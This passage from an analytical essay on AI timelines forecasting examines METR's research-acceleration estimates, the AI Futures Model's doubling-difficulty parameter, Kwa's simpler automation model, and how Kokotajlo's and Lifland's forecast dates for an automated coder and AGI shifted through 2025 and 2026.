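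Even if AI speeds up only well-specified tasks, it could still speed up AI research considerably, because much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. However, the work that AI had not automated would then become the bottleneck, so if the pace of research doubled, it would be more likely to level off than to keep accelerating.

Anthropic is also only one company, and part of its progress may have been catching up, because it was behind on the public index for some time. So METR's lower figure of 1.4x for all developers is the better starting point for forecasts about the field. That figure includes Anthropic's models, so the average for the other developers may be even lower. But METR did not have the same access to other companies' unreleased models, and an acceleration at those companies could be as invisible from outside as Anthropic's was.

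The strongest evidence against a general acceleration is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If the old trend was a doubling every four months and OpenAI had sped up as much as Anthropic, the horizon should have quadrupled over that period. It fell well short of doubling, which is hard to reconcile with such a speedup, even allowing for changes in which tasks staff choose to delegate.

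Naam's data and METR's assessment don't directly contradict each other. They concern different companies, and AI could speed up research through many short tasks without handling longer ones reliably. A researcher who tries ten ideas a week instead of two may make progress faster even if none of the tasks is longer than before. But this gain is limited, because once implementation takes almost no time, speeding it up further saves little. The compounding in Cotra's calculation requires AI to keep taking on new parts of the work, and OpenAI's data on real tasks show little sign of that so far.

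## The AI Futures Model and other forecasts: how the curve moved the dates

AI 2027's first model combined two reasons for acceleration. AI might speed up research, as METR now thinks it does at Anthropic, and time-horizon doublings might get easier even without that speedup. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a successor, the AI Futures Model, which separates the two, so a forecaster can switch off the second and see how far the dates move.

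### How the model works

In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) extend METR's trend to the 80% time horizon they think an automated coder would need. They then adjust the resulting date for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays it, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward. They also adjust for successive doublings of the time horizon getting easier or harder.

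The model tracks effective compute and uses Jones's research equation to describe how algorithms improve. Research effort in that equation depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Running experiments takes both coding labour and compute, and neither easily replaces the other.

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding, which raises research effort and so speeds up further growth. This feedback is weak at first. Programmers duplicate some of each other's work, so AI assistance equivalent to four times as many programmers only about doubles coding speed, and the number of experiments less than doubles.

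The doubling-difficulty factor, d, links effective compute to the time horizon. If the next horizon doubling takes g doublings of effective compute, the one after takes d × g, the next d² × g, and so on. The first n doublings together take

g × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

doublings of effective compute. This is the same series as for shrinking doubling times, with effective compute in place of calendar time. If d is 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 × g doublings of effective compute. If d is 1, it never does.

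The effect of d is easier to picture in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts the index at 161 in August 2026, rising 15 points a year. If the horizon's first doubling from there takes four months, it takes 5 points. With a d of 0.92, each doubling takes 8% fewer points than the last, so the tenth takes only 2.4. The horizon becomes infinite at a score of about 224, in late 2030, even though the index rises linearly throughout.

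### Separating d from research feedback

The feedback changes how fast effective compute grows, and d changes how much effective compute each horizon doubling needs. Horizon doublings can therefore speed up even when d is 1, if AI speeds up research enough. They can also slow down when d is 0.92, if the growth rate of effective compute falls by more than 8% during each doubling.

The table shows what happens to the model's dates when only d changes, except in the last row.

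| Settings | Milestone | d below 1 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website defaults | superintelligence | July 2034 (d = 0.92) | after 2045 |
| Parameters chosen to match a 2027 scenario | superintelligence | December 2027 (d = 0.85) | November 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, December 2025 | automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, with a four-month doubling time | automated coder | not given | 2030 |

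The next table uses a simple calculation to show where such large differences come from. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate, that AI gives no extra help with research, and that the horizon currently doubles every 5.5 months, as the forecasters estimated in December 2025. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, it gives the date at which the horizon reaches each of three possible requirements for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median requirement was three years of work, and Lifland's was 125 years.

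| Required 80% horizon | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | May 2029 | September 2028 | March 2028 |
| 3 years | September 2031 | October 2029 | September 2028 |
| 125 years | March 2034 | July 2030 | December 2028 |

With a d of 0.92, these dates are close to the model's own. Kokotajlo's published median was late 2029, and the model gave late 2030 with Lifland's parameters. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation omits both the feedback and the slowdown in inputs, which shift the dates in opposite directions.

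With a d of 1, the full model's dates are much later than the calculation's. Kokotajlo's parameters give 2034 instead of 2031, and a user who set d to 1 on the website got an automated coder only in 2042. The forecasters expect growth in compute and staff to slow over time. A small increase in d therefore delays the dates in two ways, because more effective compute is needed and the additional compute accumulates more slowly. Before coding is fully automated, the feedback from AI research is too weak to compensate.

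The feedback matters more once AI can do all the coding. Further acceleration then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a version of the condition that r exceeds 1. With the median parameters, taste improves too slowly, and if it were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. So in the median case, the first stage is superexponential because of d, and any later software explosion would need more favourable assumptions.

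### What the data can say about d

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticised this dependence on d. He argued that changing d alone could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d.

METR's record is consistent with a d of 0.92. The 50% horizon doubled about 14 times in the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If effective compute grew steadily and d was 0.92 throughout, the first doubling would have taken 9.6 months and the last about three. Recent measurements imply 3.2 to 4.7 months, depending on METR's analysis choices, so a d of 0.92 is at the fast end of that range. A d of 0.95 also fits, as does a d of 1 with a trend break in 2024. If d falls below 1 only at horizons of weeks or months, as Lifland suspects, past data can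 hardly help to estimate it.

Kokotajlo didn't treat the 2024 speed-up as evidence for a lower d. He thought the rapid growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to become superexponential. In December 2025 he expected the pace to start slowing towards its long-run average around then, but it hadn't done so by April, when he shortened his estimate of the doubling time.

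The forecasters' main reason for a d below 1 is the argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo discussed a toy version with a physicist who had called superexponential growth "unphysical". In this version, both people and AI make steady progress the longer they work on a task. AI starts ahead because of its knowledge, but people progress faster. People overtake the AI after

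(a0 − h0)/(h − a) hours,

where a0 and h0 are the starting levels and a and h are the rates of progress. If the AI starts 10 units ahead and people progress at 1 unit an hour, an AI that manages 0.5 units an hour stays ahead for 20 hours. At 0.75 it stays ahead for 40 hours, at 0.875 for 80, and at 1 for ever.

The toy model gives a reason for acceleration, but d depends on how the AI's rate improves. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to the rate, each horizon doubling takes half as many doublings of effective compute as the last, and d is 0.5. If every doubling of effective compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, d is exactly 1 and the AI never catches up. The premise that AI will outperform people at every length rules out the second case, but not a d very close to 1.

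The physicist objected that progress on a task flattens out with more time, for both people and AI, and that chess engines kept improving at a steady rate after they passed the best players, without anything becoming infinite. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines are a simplification but said that curved ones led to the same qualitative result. The chess example doesn't really settle the dispute, because a chess rating isn't measured in human working time.

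Random errors provide a better reason to expect a d of 1. Suppose an AI has a small, fixed probability of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 80% horizon is then about 0.22 divided by that probability, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If errors halve at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially and stays finite. But if the AI can notice and repair its mistakes, as people do on long projects, mistakes stop accumulating with task length and the argument for a d below 1 is much stronger.

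### Why d and the required horizon belong together

The physicist also thought an 80% horizon of one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo said it was reasonable to combine an exponential with a lower requirement, and that the team had built the model to allow this.

Many forecasters would change only d, as the sensitivity figures do, but the requirement also affects the date. In the calculation above, a d of 1 with a one-month requirement gives May 2029, while a d of 0.92 with a 125-year requirement gives July 2030. Someone who rejects superexponential growth can therefore expect an automated coder sooner than someone who accepts it, if they also set a lower requirement.

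Using d to bring dates forward also faces a deeper objection. Suppose that an automated coder needs a certain level of ability, whatever its measured horizon on METR's tasks. A lower d then lengthens the horizon AI will have at that level, but doesn't make AI reach it sooner. The model gives an earlier date only because the forecasters fix the required horizon first and work back to the ability. Kokotajlo recognised part of this problem. When he ran the model with a d of 1, he doubted whether he should have kept the old horizon requirement, because a different curve changes what a given horizon means.

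The 2028–2050 range is best read as showing how little the time horizon alone constrains the forecast. It somewhat overstates how much forecasters should disagree about the date, since some of the combinations behind it are hard to defend.

### A forecast without d

Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out the time horizon. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. People do only the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The model never reaches full automation, but its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

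This date hardly depends on acceleration. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI can do three-eighths of the tasks in January 2026, software efficiency grows 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x a year. If those growth rates continued, AI would be able to do 99% of the tasks in September 2031. In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows very fast but subexponentially, because better ideas get harder to find and compute growth slows after 2029. Labour has an exponent of about 0.2 at the middle of his ranges, so the hundredfold gain in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

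The uncertainty about d reappears as uncertainty about how quickly capability turns into automation. In Kwa's ranges, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4 and 67 times more effective compute. With steady growth, those extremes put 99% automation between about the start of 2029 and mid-2034. This range is much narrower than the one d produces, but it relies on the S-curve, on which going from 90% to 99% takes about as many doublings of effective compute as going from 50% to 90%. If the last tenth of research is much harder to automate, the date could be much later.

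Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He also thinks it can't be tested on past data, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The result is still useful evidence that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't need a superexponential horizon, though such a forecast does need compute and software to keep growing quickly for several more years.

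### From late 2029 to mid-2028

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

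They didn't publish the effect of each change, but the earlier calculation gives a rough estimate. With a d of 0.92, a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time, the date is October 2029. A four-month doubling time moves it 12 months earlier, to October 2028, and the lower requirement moves it another two and a half months, to July 2028. The shorter doubling time accounts for about four-fifths of Kokotajlo's shift. For Lifland, the same method gives a shift of about ten months, a little over half of the published change. The rest may come from the newer models' higher horizons, or from adjustments he makes outside the model.

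The new doubling time was only partly a result of new data. The forecasters cited three new models that continued the fast trend seen since 2024 (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), their own reanalysis of older points, and METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1, which had shortened the measured doubling time by changing the tasks. They lowered the requirement based on a judgement about what an existing measurement means.

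### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the forecasters agreed that different views about d could lead to "vastly different predictions", and Lifland and colleagues had added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs. The one they trust most extrapolates coding uplift, assuming that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder arrives around May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32x, the full model's median, delays this by only about four months. The date is more sensitive to current uplift. If that were 1.04x, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the date would be spring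 2030.

The weak point is the data behind the doubling time. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues. METR's trials show how unreliable such self-reports can be. A constant bias would matter less, because it would affect the level of uplift more than its growth.

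The other new method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, but the forecasters admit that they may have steered the results towards their existing views without noticing. The three measures also overlap, since better coding agents raise all of them.

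The August revision also fixed an error that counted AI's help twice. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and AI already makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Without AI, each doubling would take 5.2 months. The old code treated four months as the pace without AI and then applied the speed-up, which would give 3.1 months. The error was small while AI helped little, but it would have grown as AI became more useful.

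Overall, the dates moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered that to 60% to account for factors the model leaves out. The forecasters also stated for the first time that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier dates were ambiguous on this point, so the old and new dates aren't strictly comparable.

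The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by 24 November, nearly three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic. That report is relevant to the research feedback, and the model could account for it with a higher uplift, but the report contains no direct evidence about d. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within about a year likewise relies entirely on feedback.

### The published dates side by side

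The first row of the table compares two extrapolations of METR's data, and the other rows show how forecasts changed over time. The last column gives the main reason for the difference in each row.

| Forecast | First date | Second date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon at 50%, METR's 2025 data | 2030 (long-run trend) | November 2027 (143-day doublings from o3; calculated) | later starting point and shorter doubling time |
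| Superhuman coder, Lifland's median parameters, April to December 2025 | January 2027 | December 2031 | changed model |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo, December 2025 to April 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2028 | shorter doubling time |
| Automated coder, Lifland, same period | early 2032 | mid-2030 | shorter doubling time, about half |
| Automated coder, August 2026 | April's medians | slightly earlier | added methods |
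| AGI, Kokotajlo, January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 | December 2030 | changed arguments and model |
| AGI, Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 | January 2035 | corrected and replaced model |

METR's 2030 date for month-long tasks comes from its long-run trend line, but o3 was already above that line in April 2025. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives December 2028, and the 143-day doubling time among 2024 models gives November 2027. More than half of the gap between 2030 and November 2027 therefore comes from starting at the newest model, which assumes its lead over the trend is permanent.

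The largest shift was almost five years, for the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about two years of it to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, one year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one year to counting compute for experiments as an input. They attribute the last year to new parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected. By this breakdown, new data on AI capabilities explain about an eighth of the shift. For comparison, using an exponential instead of the accelerating curve in the old model would have moved its date by 20 months, to September 2028.

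### Forecasts that don't rest on one curve

Kokotajlo and Lifland had been forecasting AGI for years before they built these models. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their medians from 2018 onwards. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and reached 2031 in April 2025.

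Both medians then moved later during 2025, while METR's measured horizons were rising quickly. Lifland attributes his July move to 2033 to corrections to the AI 2027 model and to METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. He moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. In April 2026, both forecasters' medians for an AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work moved earlier by about a year and a half. The reversal within a few months suggests that these medians are less stable than the trends they are based on, and that a change of a year or two is weak evidence about AI itself.

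New data can change a forecast even when the method stays the same. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a different type of model, estimates the training compute AGI would need by comparison with the human brain, and it originally gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With updated inputs, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median parameters. Neither model relies on superexponential horizon growth, though both include AI's effect on research.

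Groups of forecasters differ even more than the models. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. This 69-year gap is more than three times the range that METR found for d. Such surveys don't require choosing a growth curve, but their dates depend heavily on how the question defines AGI.
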